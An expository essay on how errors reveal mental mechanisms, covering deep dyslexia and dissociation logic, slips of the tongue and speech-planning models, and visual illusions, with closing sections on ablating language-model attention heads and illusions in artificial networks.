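# Errors and Dissociations as Evidence about Mechanism in Cognitive Neuropsychology

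## How can mistakes and breakdowns show how a mind works?

Cognitive neuropsychologists study people who have lost part of an ability, usually through a stroke or a head injury, to learn how that ability works in everyone else. They are more interested in the mind than the brain, so they might ask what steps lie between seeing a printed word and saying it but care little about which part of the cortex carries out each step. When a patient loses one skill but keeps a closely related one, or makes mistakes of one peculiar type, researchers ask what kind of normal system could go wrong in that way. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, reason similarly from slips of the tongue, and vision scientists from illusions.

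One of the field's founding cases is a man known in the literature as GR. In 1944, aged twenty and on active service, he fell from a lorry, and a bullet from his own gun passed through the left side of his brain. His speech slowly came back, but his reading mostly did not. Some twenty years later, Marshall and Newcombe showed him single printed words, and he read "daughter" as "sister", "canary" as "parrot" and "liberty" as "freedom" (*Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia*, 1966). The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), cites a stranger error of GR's, in which he read "guilty" as "hangman".

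GR was not generally confused. He scored at or above average on tests that needed no words, and he could repeat any word spoken to him. Over two weeks, Marshall and Newcombe gave him about 2,000 words to read. Of the words with a clear grammatical class, he read 45% of the nouns correctly, 16% of the adjectives and 6% of the verbs. He could read none of the twenty prepositions. Of his errors on nouns, 69% were related in meaning to the printed word. Marshall and Newcombe considered whether he was saying whatever the word brought to mind, but people who do that often give opposites, and GR never did. He could also pronounce the words he missed. For example, he read "thunder" as "storm" and "storm" as "thunder".

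Theories of reading at the time held that a reader first turns print into sound and then finds the meaning of the sound, as a listener does. If that conversion partly fails, the reader should say something that sounds like the printed word, and if it fails completely, the reader should have no access to the meaning. "Guilty" and "hangman" have no speech sound in common, yet GR had clearly come near the meaning. According to the psychologist Andy Young, whom Davies quotes, when Newcombe first told Marshall about such errors, he replied that they were "impossible" and that she must be mistaken.

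One patient was enough to change the theory because his errors should have been impossible under the old one. If print can reach meaning without passing through sound, the reading system must contain a direct path from spelling to meaning, so theorists added one beside the path through sound. *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (Caramazza and Coltheart, 2006) compares such a case to a five-sided snow crystal, which would disprove a theory that allows only three, six or twelve sides. The two families of theory that now dominate research on reading both connect spelling, sound and meaning, but they still disagree about how the connections work, as the review *The reading brain* explains.

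How much healthy readers use the direct path is a separate question. English spelling is irregular, which gives readers a reason to recognise whole words, but Spanish spelling is so regular that a reader could in principle use letter-to-sound rules alone. Yet Davies and Cuetos (2006), in *Acquired Dyslexia in Spanish*, found much the same disorder, now called deep dyslexia, in a Spanish patient. She could not read invented words, but she read many real ones and made errors of meaning on others. Davies and Cuetos concluded that skilled readers recognise whole words even where regular spelling makes this unnecessary.

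### Slips, illusions and losses

A slip of the tongue is a mistake by a healthy speaker, such as saying "fork" when they meant "spoon". To learn from slips, researchers have to assume that the same machinery produces both slips and correct speech. They also have to assume that recorded slips are a fair sample of all slips, which is doubtful because listeners notice some kinds more easily than others. The first assumption makes it natural to explain slips and patients' errors together. Caramazza and Coltheart point to a model of speech production by the psychologist Gary Dell and his colleagues that applies to both normal speech and aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

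Illusions are more regular than slips. Two lines of equal length look unequal when the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Researchers start from the assumption that the error is a side effect of a process that normally serves vision well. If so, the conditions that strengthen or abolish the illusion give clues to the rule the process follows.

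Brain damage can selectively remove an ability for good, which gives researchers years to test what is left, but they have to make stronger assumptions to interpret the results. They must assume that what remains works roughly as it did before the injury, with nothing new added. They must also assume that the patient's mind was once organised like other people's, or the findings would apply only to that patient. *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017) lists four such assumptions and judges them all defensible.

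### Parts and dissociations

A *cognitive architecture* is the set of processes and stores that make up a mind or a model, and the connections between them, described without reference to the physical parts that carry them out. Researchers usually draw it as a *box-and-arrow diagram*, with a box for each process or store and an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Such a diagram can leave what happens inside a box quite vague.

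A *module* is a component that works with some independence and that damage could in principle impair without affecting the others. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word more strictly, for components that also tend to have other properties, such as working automatically and without access to the rest of what a person knows. Cognitive neuropsychology doesn't need the stricter definition. Caramazza and Coltheart observe that research on patients with disordered beliefs has been going fairly well, although Fodor held that belief formation is not modular and that science could therefore make no progress on it.

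An *association*, in which two impairments occur together, is weak evidence of a shared component, because one stroke may damage two separate components that lie side by side in the brain. In a *single dissociation*, one patient does badly on one task and well on another. In a *double dissociation*, a second patient shows the opposite pattern. Chater and Ganis, in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (1991), illustrate the difference with the body. Many people can walk but not run, but this single dissociation does not mean that running and walking use different legs, since running just puts more demand on the same ones. A broken leg prevents running but not throwing, while a broken arm does the opposite, and this double dissociation does reflect separate limbs.

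### Reasoning from effect to cause

We can predict fairly easily what a known machine will do when a known part breaks. Neuropsychologists have to do the reverse and infer from faulty behaviour how a machine that nobody has seen works. Chater and Ganis call this an inverse problem, meaning one that runs from effects back to causes and inherently allows more than one solution.

GR's errors show that print reached meaning, but they do not establish what had gone wrong. Marshall and Newcombe placed the fault between the meaning of a word and its spoken form. They thought GR read "bush" as "tree" because he had found the right entry in his mental dictionary but turned only part of it into speech. Some of his remarks fit this well. Shown "college", he said "school" and then added that it was not an ordinary one. But a patient could also make errors of meaning because the meanings themselves have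 become blurred, or because print reaches them imperfectly. *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* describes deep dyslexia as a disorder that can arise at any of these three points, and discusses a patient, LW, who understood written words perfectly well but could read aloud only 48% of highly concrete words and 8% of abstract ones. *Deep dyslexia and the right-hemisphere hypothesis for semantic paralexia* defends, against Marshall and a colleague, the more radical view that errors of meaning arise in the right hemisphere. If that is correct, the errors may be evidence about a second reading system in the brain and reveal little about the damaged one.

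Chater and Ganis used a small electronic circuit to show how far this reasoning can go wrong. The circuit can either repeat a stream of signals as they arrive or hold on to one signal and ignore the rest. It consists of seven simple logic gates, and when one groups the gates into larger parts, each part contributes to both jobs. Chater and Ganis broke the circuit in thirty ways by cutting wires and damaging components. Five of the breaks stopped the repeating but left the holding intact, nine did the reverse, and sixteen ruined both. A neuropsychologist who had only these results would wrongly infer that the circuit has one part for repeating and another for holding.

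Chater and Ganis also say that double dissociations will *typically* mislead. One circuit is enough to show that they can mislead, but not that they typically do. The results did contain a warning, because two of the breaks made the output flip endlessly between two values, which none of the box diagrams that Chater and Ganis tried could explain. Someone who had counted only successes and failures would have missed this.

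Davies grants that no pattern of loss guarantees a conclusion about the mind's parts, but does not see this as a problem, since no science deduces its theories from its data. Cognitive neuropsychology works by *inference to the best explanation*, in which researchers accept the theory that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A dissociation is useful evidence if it shifts support from one theory to another, as GR's errors did. The strength of the argument therefore depends on which rivals researchers have thought of, and it can weaken years later if someone proposes a new one, even if nothing about the patients has changed.

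### From Wernicke to the 1980s

In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke published a model of language in which one region of the left hemisphere stores the sounds of words, another stores the movements for saying them, and nerve fibres connect the two. Roelofs (2024), in *Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*, re-examines the patients Wernicke relied on. Susanne Rother spoke fluently but with wrong words, and understood speech poorly. After her death Wernicke found damage in her left temporal lobe. Rosina Peter understood speech but could produce almost none, and her damage lay further forward. Wernicke called the existence of the two disorders irrefutable proof of two language centres. This was a bold form of the argument from double dissociation, made some eighty years before anyone gave it that name. The evidence was thin, because Rother also had dementia and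 a brain that had shrunk throughout, and Wernicke admitted that his notes on her lacked detail.

Ludwig Lichtheim and others developed the model in diagrams of centres and connecting lines, and became known as the diagram-makers. Their influence faded after the First World War. According to Caramazza and Coltheart, this was because the diagram-makers had failed to find the components they proposed in the brain, which exposed them to harsh criticism from neurologists such as Henry Head, and because behaviourists had driven talk of inner processes out of psychology.

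Inner processes became respectable again in the 1950s and 1960s, when psychologists began to describe the mind as a system that handles information. The neurologist Norman Geschwind revived Wernicke's model. Marshall and Newcombe's work on reading and Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington's papers on memory showed that studies of single patients could contribute to the new psychology. An Oxford conference on deep dyslexia followed in the late 1970s, the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* began in 1984, and the field had its own textbook by the end of the 1980s.

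### Artificial networks

Around the same time, psychologists began to build artificial neural networks as models of reading and speech, and to damage those as well. These networks consist of many simple *units*. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. A training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, example after example, until the network's output is close to the right answer. The units are usually arranged in *layers*, each feeding the next. Psychologists call such a network a *connectionist network* when they use it to model a mental ability. The language models behind today's chatbots are far larger networks. Their layers typically contain *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier in a text to the current position, and a *feed-forward block*, which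 then processes each position separately. *Ablation* means deliberately removing part of a network or overwriting that part's output, for instance with zeros, to see what changes.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), used ablation to produce something they liken to deep dyslexia. In the language model Llama-2-7b, they identified some attention heads that copy text piece by piece and others that copy the meanings of whole words. When they ablated the piece-by-piece heads, the model's copying of nonsense collapsed much faster than its translation of words, and it paraphrased a passage that it had previously copied exactly, replacing "cases" with "times". Ablating the meaning heads harmed translation but spared the copying of nonsense. Feucht and colleagues could choose the damage, undo it and try again, whereas Marshall and Newcombe studied one man with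 a bullet wound and could not repeat the injury. But Feucht and colleagues had already sorted the heads by what each one carries, so the damage, unlike that from a bullet, followed a boundary they had drawn themselves.

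## What do slips of the tongue show about how speech is planned?

Healthy speakers make slips of the tongue far less often than GR misread words. Levelt (1993) reports that 200,000 words of recorded speech contained 86 wrongly chosen words and 105 other slips, or about one slip per thousand words. Researchers therefore have to collect slips patiently. The Viennese philologist Rudolf Meringer published about 8,800 German examples in 1895 and 1908, and recorded each speaker's birth date, schooling and tiredness. *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (Fromkin, 1971) draws on some 600 English errors, which Fromkin collected without recording such details. *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (Garrett, 1975) draws on about 3,400 more, which Garrett and a colleague at MIT gathered over three and a half years, many from their own speech.

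### Words keep their class and sounds keep their position

The most useful slips for theory are *exchanges*, in which two parts of a sentence swap places. The parts can be whole words, as in "She donated a library to the book", or single sounds, as in "The nipper is zarrow" for "The zipper is narrow".

In 84 of Garrett's 97 exchanges of whole words (87%), both words belonged to the same grammatical class, such as two nouns or two verbs. When two words exchanged only a sound, they shared a class in 23 of 119 cases (19%). Distance might explain part of this difference, because sounds mostly move between close neighbours, and neighbours such as an adjective and its noun usually differ in class. But the difference remains among exchanges with exactly one word in between, where the two words shared a class in 37 of 49 word exchanges and 15 of 56 sound exchanges. Butterworth's *Speech errors* quotes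 later figures from Garrett that show a smaller gap, with 85% for words and 39% for sounds.

When two sounds change places in a slip of the tongue, they are usually the first sounds of their words. Consonants change places with consonants and vowels with vowels, and Garrett found virtually no plausible exceptions to this rule.

Speakers then adjust the rest of the sentence to fit the slip. A speaker who meant "an aunt's money" said "a money's aunt", with "a" instead of "an". Fromkin heard "tap stobs" for "tab stops", and the plural ending, an *s* sound in "stops", had become the *z* sound that English requires after *b*. Garrett had about twenty examples of errors that clearly required such an adjustment, and the speaker made it every time.

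Grammatical endings often stay behind when a word moves. Someone who meant "She's already packed two trunks" said "She's already trunked two packs". The two words changed places, but the past tense stayed in the verb's position and the plural in the noun's. Garrett counted 46 exchanges in which an ending or some other part of a word stayed behind, and in 30 of them the words belonged to different grammatical classes. In this respect, these slips resemble exchanges of sounds more than exchanges of whole words.

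### From grammar to sound

The way misplaced words adjust to their new positions is evidence of the order in which speakers plan speech. The linguist Joseph Stemberger published an especially clear example in 1982. A speaker who meant "They must be too tight for you" said "You must be too tight for them". If the speaker had chosen the sounds of both pronouns before the pronouns swapped places, the result would have been "You must be too tight for they". But the speaker said "them", the form English requires after "for". The speaker therefore moved something more abstract than the spoken word "they", something like "third person, plural", and found the sounds for it only once it was in its new position.

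Fromkin used many such examples to describe speech planning as a series of stages. A speaker starts with a meaning, builds a grammatical structure for it and sets the sentence's intonation, then looks up the words and puts their sounds in order. Pronunciation rules apply next, which is why the plural in "stobs" could adapt to a misplaced *b*. Commands to the muscles come last.

Garrett arrived at a similar sequence by asking what constrains each type of slip. At what he called the *functional level*, the speaker chooses words and gives them grammatical roles. Words of the same class can fill similar roles, so they are the ones that get confused, and they can be far apart because the speaker has not yet fixed the word order. At the *positional level*, the speaker inserts the words, now with their sounds, into an ordered frame that already contains the grammatical endings. Sounds change places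 at this level, mostly between neighbouring words, and a word inserted in the wrong slot takes the ending already there. The distances fit this account. Among exchanges with at least one word in between, about half of the word exchanges spanned two words or more, but only about a sixth of the sound exchanges did.

The case for ordered stages is strong, although a late check that corrected "they" could also have produced "them" in Stemberger's example. Garrett himself accepted that the adjustments might come from a kind of editing. It is harder to tell whether each stage is independent of the next, because a speaker could choose words before sounds and still let the sounds influence the choice of words.

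### Do the stages leak?

If the stages are independent, a speaker who is choosing a word for its meaning has no information yet about its sound. Wrong words should sound like the intended ones no more often than they would by chance. A speaker who is arranging sounds no longer consults the vocabulary, so misplaced sounds should form real words only by chance. Garrett's collection seemed to fit these predictions. He saw no sign that exchanged words tended to sound alike, and he wrote that sound errors produced invented words as often as real ones. But he judged the similarity of words himself and did not estimate what chance would produce.

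Dell and Reich (1981), in *Stages in sentence production*, tested these predictions on a collection of errors, and both failed. Misplaced sounds tended to create real words, a pattern now called *lexical bias*. Wrong words tended to sound like the intended ones, and many resembled them in both sound and meaning, as "rat" resembles "cat". An excess of errors similar in both ways is called the *mixed error effect*. Dell and Reich kept the idea of stages but proposed that some information passes between them through the mental dictionary, so that each decision slightly changes the probability of another.

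Independent stages could produce a mixed error through two separate faults in the same word, but this should happen less than once in a million words, since on Levelt's count each type of fault affects roughly one word in two thousand. Some mixed errors will instead arise because words related in meaning happen to sound alike, as "cat" and "rat" do. The argument against strict stages therefore depends on there being more mixed errors than such coincidences would produce.

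Butterworth found a similar problem in *blends*, in which a speaker merges two words when either would have fit, such as "grastly" from "grizzly" and "ghastly". The two words compete because they mean similar things, and if speech is planned in strict stages, there is no reason for them to sound alike as well. Yet in 29 of 65 blends that Fromkin had collected, at least half of the sounds in one word also occurred in the other. Butterworth thought chance was an unlikely explanation, but he could not calculate how unlikely because nobody had reliable figures for how alike two arbitrary words sound.

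Butterworth also revived some of Meringer's older examples, which seem to involve two thoughts at once. When Meringer asked a man about his sick horse, the man began his answer with "draut", which is not a German word. He was saying that the illness might last ("dauert") another month, and he explained that he had also been thinking what a sad ("traurige") story it was. Butterworth argued that a model which turns one message at a time into speech cannot easily explain why the two words merged, or why they merged where they sound similar. However, the example relies on the man's own account of his thoughts, which he gave only after Meringer questioned him.

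Gary Dell developed the idea of leakage into a full model in 1986. The model is a network of units for meanings, words and sounds. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that represents how ready it is for use, and activation spreads along the connections in both directions. Suppose a speaker wants to say "cat". The meaning activates the word "cat" most, and also activates "dog" and "rat" a little because they share parts of the meaning. The word "cat" activates its three sounds, which send some activation back to every word that contains them, including "rat" and "mat". "Rat" therefore receives activation from both meaning and sound, while "dog" receives it only from meaning and "mat" only from sound. If random variation leads the speaker to pick a wrong word, "rat" is the most likely one.

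The same feedback produces lexical bias, the tendency of sound errors to form real words. As Santiago, Pérez and colleagues (2023) describe in *Frequency effects in Spanish phonological speech errors*, when a wrong sound becomes active and happens to complete a real word, it activates that word, which in turn strengthens the wrong sound. An invented word has no unit in the network, so it cannot support its sounds in this way. Dell's model still selects a word before its sounds. Researchers later fitted a version of the model to patients' naming errors.

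### A monitor instead of feedback

Levelt defended a model in which information flows only one way. *Lexical Access* (Cutler, 2002) describes a network of this type, in which a concept activates a *lemma*, an entry for a word that includes its grammatical properties but not its sounds, and the lemma activates the word's spoken form. In Levelt's version, speakers prepare the sounds of only the word they have selected, and those sounds do not influence the selection.

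He explained lexical bias by proposing that speakers check what they are about to say. Garrett had already noticed that people break off in the middle of an exchange much more often than they complete one, so they must detect many slips very quickly. Some slips are never spoken aloud, since people who recite a tongue twister silently report making mistakes. If this internal monitor rejects invented words more reliably than real ones, the slips that get past it will include a disproportionate number of real words, even if the process that produces the slips favours neither. Mixed errors could have a similar explanation, because a wrong word that resembles the right one in both sound and meaning is easy to overlook.

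Natural slips can't easily settle the matter, because researchers can't control what the speaker intends to say or what a slip would produce. In 1975 Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay introduced a laboratory method, called SLIP, that controls both. Participants silently read a series of word pairs that start with *d* and then *b*, such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", without knowing which pair they will have to say aloud. When they are signaled to say "barn door", which starts with *b* and then *d*, some say "darn bore" instead. The experimenter can compare these slips with those on a pair such as "dart board", where the same kind of exchange would produce the nonsense "bart doard".

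Participants slip more often when the result is a pair of real words. Baars and his colleagues attributed this preference to editing, and found that it disappeared when participants saw only invented words. This finding supports their explanation, because an editor could stop checking for real words when none are expected, whereas feedback from sounds to words should continue whatever is on the list. But an editor that can change its standards to suit the task is also harder to refute, because a theorist can adjust it to fit almost any result.

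### What listeners miss

Both sides relied largely on slips that people had heard and written down. Fromkin acknowledged that many errors "are not 'heard' at all", and she took precautions against her own wish to hear certain kinds. Listeners also repair speech without noticing. Frisch and Wright (2002), in *The phonetics of phonological speech errors*, cite the finding that people hear a word as complete even when an experimenter has replaced one of its sounds with a cough.

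The method of collection can greatly change what a researcher finds. Alderete (2022) reports in *Cross-Linguistic Trends in Speech Errors* that exchanges make up less than 1% of the errors in some collections and more than a third in others. This makes it hard to tell how common exchanges are, but it matters less for Garrett's argument, which compares exchanges with each other. A tendency to notice exchanges would mislead him only if listeners noticed exchanges between some pairs of words more readily than others. Such a bias would probably work against his result, since an exchange of two nouns leaves a grammatical sentence and so should be easier to miss.

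Newer collections rely on recordings, which researchers can slow down and replay. In *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) Cantonese*, Alderete (2024) describes how four trained listeners searched about 32 hours of podcasts and submitted 3,678 possible errors. After a second check, the team kept 2,502, or about one every 46 seconds, and rejected the rest as false starts, changes of plan, casual pronunciation or a speaker's personal habits. At 150 words a minute, Levelt's count works out to one every seven minutes. The two counts come from different languages, and the Cantonese team also accepted slightly mispronounced sounds, but a ninefold gap suggests that listeners ordinarily miss many errors.

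Most of the older regularities also appeared with a different method and in a different language. Alderete looked in the Cantonese errors for nine patterns reported mainly from European languages, including the rules about position and about consonants and vowels, and found eight. Cantonese speakers misplaced whole syllables more often than speakers of European languages do, so they may plan words in somewhat different units.

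In 1990 Richard Mowrey and Ian MacKay found a more serious problem when they measured the electrical activity of muscles in their own lips and tongues as they repeated tongue twisters. In one set of 150 recordings of "Bob flew by Bligh Bay", 48 contained tongue activity for an *l* in the wrong place. Most of this activity was weaker than a normal *l* requires, and some of the errors could not be heard. Mowrey and MacKay concluded that errors which researchers had attributed to whole sounds could be errors in commands to muscles. Frisch and Wright object that some of this activity might be normal variation, and that readings from one muscle cannot show whether other muscles moved with it.

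Frisch and Wright measured the sound itself. Nine people repeated tongue twisters such as "sit zap zoo sip", which invite speakers to confuse *s* and *z*. These sounds differ mainly in *voicing*, the vibration of the vocal cords, which is normally present in *z* and absent in *s*. Of the 832 sounds analysed, 88 had voicing for between 5% and 30% of their length, which is abnormal for either sound, so speakers had produced something in between. But some errors were complete. Thirteen intended *s* sounds had voicing throughout, while only ten had voicing for between 30% and 100% of their length. If every error were a matter of degree, the fully voiced sounds should have been rarer than the partly voiced ones.

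The measurements also showed that listening was biased. Frisch and Wright heard an *s* with even a little voicing as a *z*, but a *z* with no voicing often sounded normal to them. An earlier experiment that relied on transcripts found that speakers turn *s* into *z* more often than the reverse. The recordings suggest the opposite, so the earlier result probably reflected what the listeners could hear.

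Blended sounds are hard to reconcile with Fromkin's and Garrett's picture of the later stages, in which a speaker moves a complete sound and then pronounces it normally in its new place. Ten speakers' attempts at an *s* or a *z* even began as the wrong sound and changed to the right one without a break, producing combinations that no English word begins with. Frisch and Wright conclude that the plans for two sounds can compete, and that the mouth sometimes carries out part of each. This does not affect the argument from "them", because that argument depends on which word the speaker said, not on fine details of pronunciation.

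The same recordings are also relevant to the dispute over feedback. Swapping *s* and *z* would produce real words in two of the four tongue twisters and nonsense words in the other two. In the real-word pair, 55 of 217 intended *s* sounds had some voicing, compared with 18 of 180 in the nonsense pair. The difference also appeared in faint voicing that listeners rarely noticed. A monitor that filters out nonsense words would be unlikely to block an *s* that is still recognisable as an *s*, so this result fits feedback better. But with only two tongue twisters of each kind, some other property of the words could have caused the difference.

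Santiago and colleagues report that two large collections of natural Spanish slips contain no more real words than chance would produce. One of them, from the University of Granada, holds 8,031 errors gathered by more than 700 students. Neither feedback nor a monitor easily explains why the bias toward real words is missing, since Spanish speakers presumably have connections between sounds and words and presumably also check what they are about to say.

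## What do visual illusions show about how perception works?

In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the light reaching the eye is never enough to determine what is there. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The visual system therefore has to use past experience to infer the most likely cause of the image, without the viewer noticing. If it relies on an assumption that is usually true, the viewer will see things correctly most of the time and make a predictable mistake when the assumption is false.

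The psychologist Richard Gregory compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses, and used this idea to explain the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines with arrowheads appear to differ in length. The line whose fins splay outwards looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads. In the far corner of a room, the edges of the ceiling and floor splay outwards from the vertical line where the walls meet. If the visual system treats the line with splayed fins as a distant corner, it should also treat it as long, because a distant object has to be large to cast an image of that length. But a theorist can think of a plausible assumption for almost any illusion after the fact. Such an explanation is easier to test when the assumption also predicts the size of the error and when it will disappear.

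### Why faint patterns seem to move slowly

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned Helmholtz's best guess into a calculation. They assumed that the eye's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. The second assumption takes the form of a *prior*, a bell-shaped curve that gives the probability of each speed before the viewer has looked. It is centred on zero. The measurement supplies another bell-shaped curve, centred on the measured speed, which is wide if the measurement is noisy and narrow if it is precise. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the two curves, and the peak of the result is the best estimate:

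perceived speed = measured speed × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

A curve's variance measures its width. Suppose the measured speed is 10 and the prior is centered on 0 with a variance of 9. If the noise variance is 1, the perceived speed is 10 × 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 9. If the noise variance is 9, the two curves are equally wide, and the perceived speed is 5, halfway between 0 and 10. The same measurement counts for less when it is noisier.

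This predicts that contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern, affects how people perceive its motion. When contrast is low, the same amount of noise in each brightness reading hides more of the motion. In Weiss and colleagues' model, cutting the contrast to a third makes the noise variance nine times larger, which is the difference between the two cases above. People do judge faint moving stripes to be slower than bold ones. Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

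The same calculation explains some errors about direction. If we see only part of a moving straight edge, we can detect its motion at right angles to the edge but not along it, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing we can see. The visual system therefore has to combine the motion of several edges to work out how the whole shape is moving. When a thin rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts. No single rule that earlier theorists had proposed for combining edges fitted all these results.

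In the model, the nearly parallel sides of the thin rhombus leave its velocity uncertain, and the prior favours the diagonal motion because it is slower. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues found that, whatever the value of this number, the model never predicts that people will see thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint ones more accurately than bold ones. The experiments could therefore have contradicted the model, but their results were consistent with it.

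When people compare the speeds of two patterns, their answers depend on the ratio between the two contrasts and hardly at all on the overall contrast, which the simple model does not predict. The model did better when researchers replaced the physical contrast with a measure of how each viewer perceived it. Weiss and colleagues also had no direct evidence for the shape of the prior, and they adjusted the model's ratio by hand for each experiment. As a stricter test, they proposed checking whether people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint patterns also make large errors about direction, as they should if one number governs both kinds of error.

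### Other explanations

Some illusions may arise before the visual system makes any inference about objects. Cells in the retina respond to the difference between the light at one point and the light around it, which exaggerates edges. People see thin light and dark stripes, called Mach bands, where one shade of grey gives way to another. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes these stripes to this early filtering. A related explanation, *efficient coding*, is that the visual system has a limited capacity to carry information and uses it for the most informative parts of an image, such as edges. The two explanations are compatible, because efficient coding would explain why the visual system has such filters.

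Experiments can help show whether an illusion comes from early filtering or from inference. Researchers can show the misleading surroundings to one eye and the target to the other. Signals from the two eyes first meet in the brain, so an illusion that survives this separation cannot arise wholly in the retina. Researchers can also keep the light around a grey patch constant but change the scene so that the patch seems to lie in shadow. This should change how the patch looks if the visual system infers the colour of surfaces, but not if the illusion comes from a purely local filter.

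Distinguishing one assumption from another is harder. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, accept that faint patterns look slow but doubt that this comes from an assumption that slow motion is more likely. They trained a small artificial network, MotionNet, to recognise the speed and direction of patches of photographs that slid across its input. All speeds were equally common in training, so the network could not have learned that assumption. It still estimated low-contrast patterns to be slower, and it made the same error as humans with the thin, faint rhombus.

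Rideaux and Welchman traced the bias towards slow speeds to the photographs used to train MotionNet. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similar in brightness, so the light at each point changes less from moment to moment when the image moves slowly than when it moves quickly. Little variation in brightness is therefore a weak sign of slow motion, and MotionNet had learned to use it. When Rideaux and Welchman reversed this relationship in the training clips, new networks estimated low-contrast patterns to be faster. Networks trained mostly on fast clips still had the usual bias.

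They then tested people in a case where the two explanations make different predictions. Eight observers compared the speeds of moving patterns. Some patterns had low contrast. Others had normal contrast, but their speed kept varying, which made it hard to judge. If people rely on a belief in slow motion whenever they are unsure, both kinds of pattern should seem slow. The varying speed made people's judgements less consistent than low contrast did, but only low contrast made the patterns seem significantly slower.

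This is fairly good evidence for the contrast explanation, although a study of eight people could have missed a small slowing. The two kinds of uncertainty may also differ, because a viewer might measure a varying speed well at each moment and be unsure only of the average. Rideaux and Welchman add that their explanation can still be Bayesian, with knowledge about contrast replacing a belief that motion is usually slow. If they are right, Weiss and colleagues identified the wrong assumption, but Helmholtz's general idea could still be correct.

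### Does the hand escape the illusion?

People also use vision to guide their movements, and this guidance may not depend on what they consciously see. After carbon monoxide poisoning, a woman known as DF could no longer recognise or describe the shapes of objects, but when she reached for an object she opened her hand to suit its size. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that one visual pathway in the brain serves conscious perception and another guides action. Patients with optic ataxia seem to complete a double dissociation, because they can recognise objects but reach for them inaccurately. Researchers disagree about how well the patients' results support this proposal, so evidence from healthy people matters more.

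In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an equal disc surrounded by small circles. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale reported in 1995 that the illusion affected people's judgements of the discs but had much less effect on how wide they opened their fingers to pick one up. This became well-known evidence that grasping is guided by more accurate information than the viewer is aware of. But the participants judged size by comparing two surrounded discs and then grasped only one. In later experiments, comparing the discs directly enlarged the illusion by about half, enough to account for the difference between its effects on judgement and grip.

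Some studies found an effect on grasping, which defenders of the two pathways attributed to the fingers avoiding the circles as obstacles. In *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation with 144 participants in four laboratories, varying the size of the circles and their distance from the disc separately. If people were avoiding obstacles, their grip should have depended on the gap around the disc, regardless of the size of the circles. The results ruled out obstacle avoidance and confirmed that the illusion affects grasping.

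Robert Whitwell and Goodale objected that only a display with two surrounded discs is a fair test. In their reply, *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2016), Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues point out that Goodale's group had used single discs when the results seemed to favour its theory. They also question their critics' preferred paired-disc study, because its two measures of the perceived illusion differ (2.4 and 4.7 millimetres). According to Kopiske and colleagues, both sides now accept that a single-disc display affects grasping about as much as perception. The Ebbinghaus illusion is therefore poor evidence for two pathways, though this does not explain how DF could grasp objects whose shapes she could not describe.

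### Illusions in artificial networks

If a network makes the same errors as people, it may work in a similar way. One early example involves the Rotating Snakes, a still picture of coloured rings that most people see turning. In 2018, Eiji Watanabe and colleagues tested PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. They reported that it predicted the rings would turn in the direction people see, and predicted no rotation for a similar pattern that looks still to people. PredNet is based on *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on only the errors in its predictions. Watanabe and colleagues suggested that predictive coding might cause the illusion in people too.

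Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained for tasks such as removing noise from images could reproduce several human illusions of brightness and colour, although nobody had trained them to make such errors. Further examples followed, including one by Sun and Dekel (2021), in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*. In this illusion, dark smudges seem to appear inside white discs where the bars of a grid cross. Sun and Dekel compared how a network trained to classify photographs responded to versions of the picture with white, black and grey discs. Its activity for white discs was more like its activity for black discs than for some shades of grey, which rarely happened with pictures that cause no illusion.

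Researchers must infer from a neural network's responses whether it is subject to an illusion, so the result may depend on how they analyze those responses. In *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, Jang and Sinha (2025) tested networks with the Ebbinghaus illusion and other size illusions. The strength of the networks' responses at the target's location depended on the target's true size and not on its surroundings. But when they decoded size from the whole pattern of activity in the deeper layers, they found errors like those people make.

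The PredNet result has had the most thorough follow-up. In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) confirmed that the network from Watanabe's group predicted rotation for the coloured Rotating Snakes. However, it predicted no rotation for a greyscale version, which also appears to rotate when people look at it.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten new copies of PredNet on the same videos, which came from cameras worn by visitors to Disney World. The copies differed only in their random initial connection strengths. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted rotation in the opposite direction, and five predicted weak or non-rotational motion. None predicted rotation for the greyscale picture. Ten more networks trained on greyscale videos also failed to predict it, so the failure was not just due to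 a lack of training on greyscale images.

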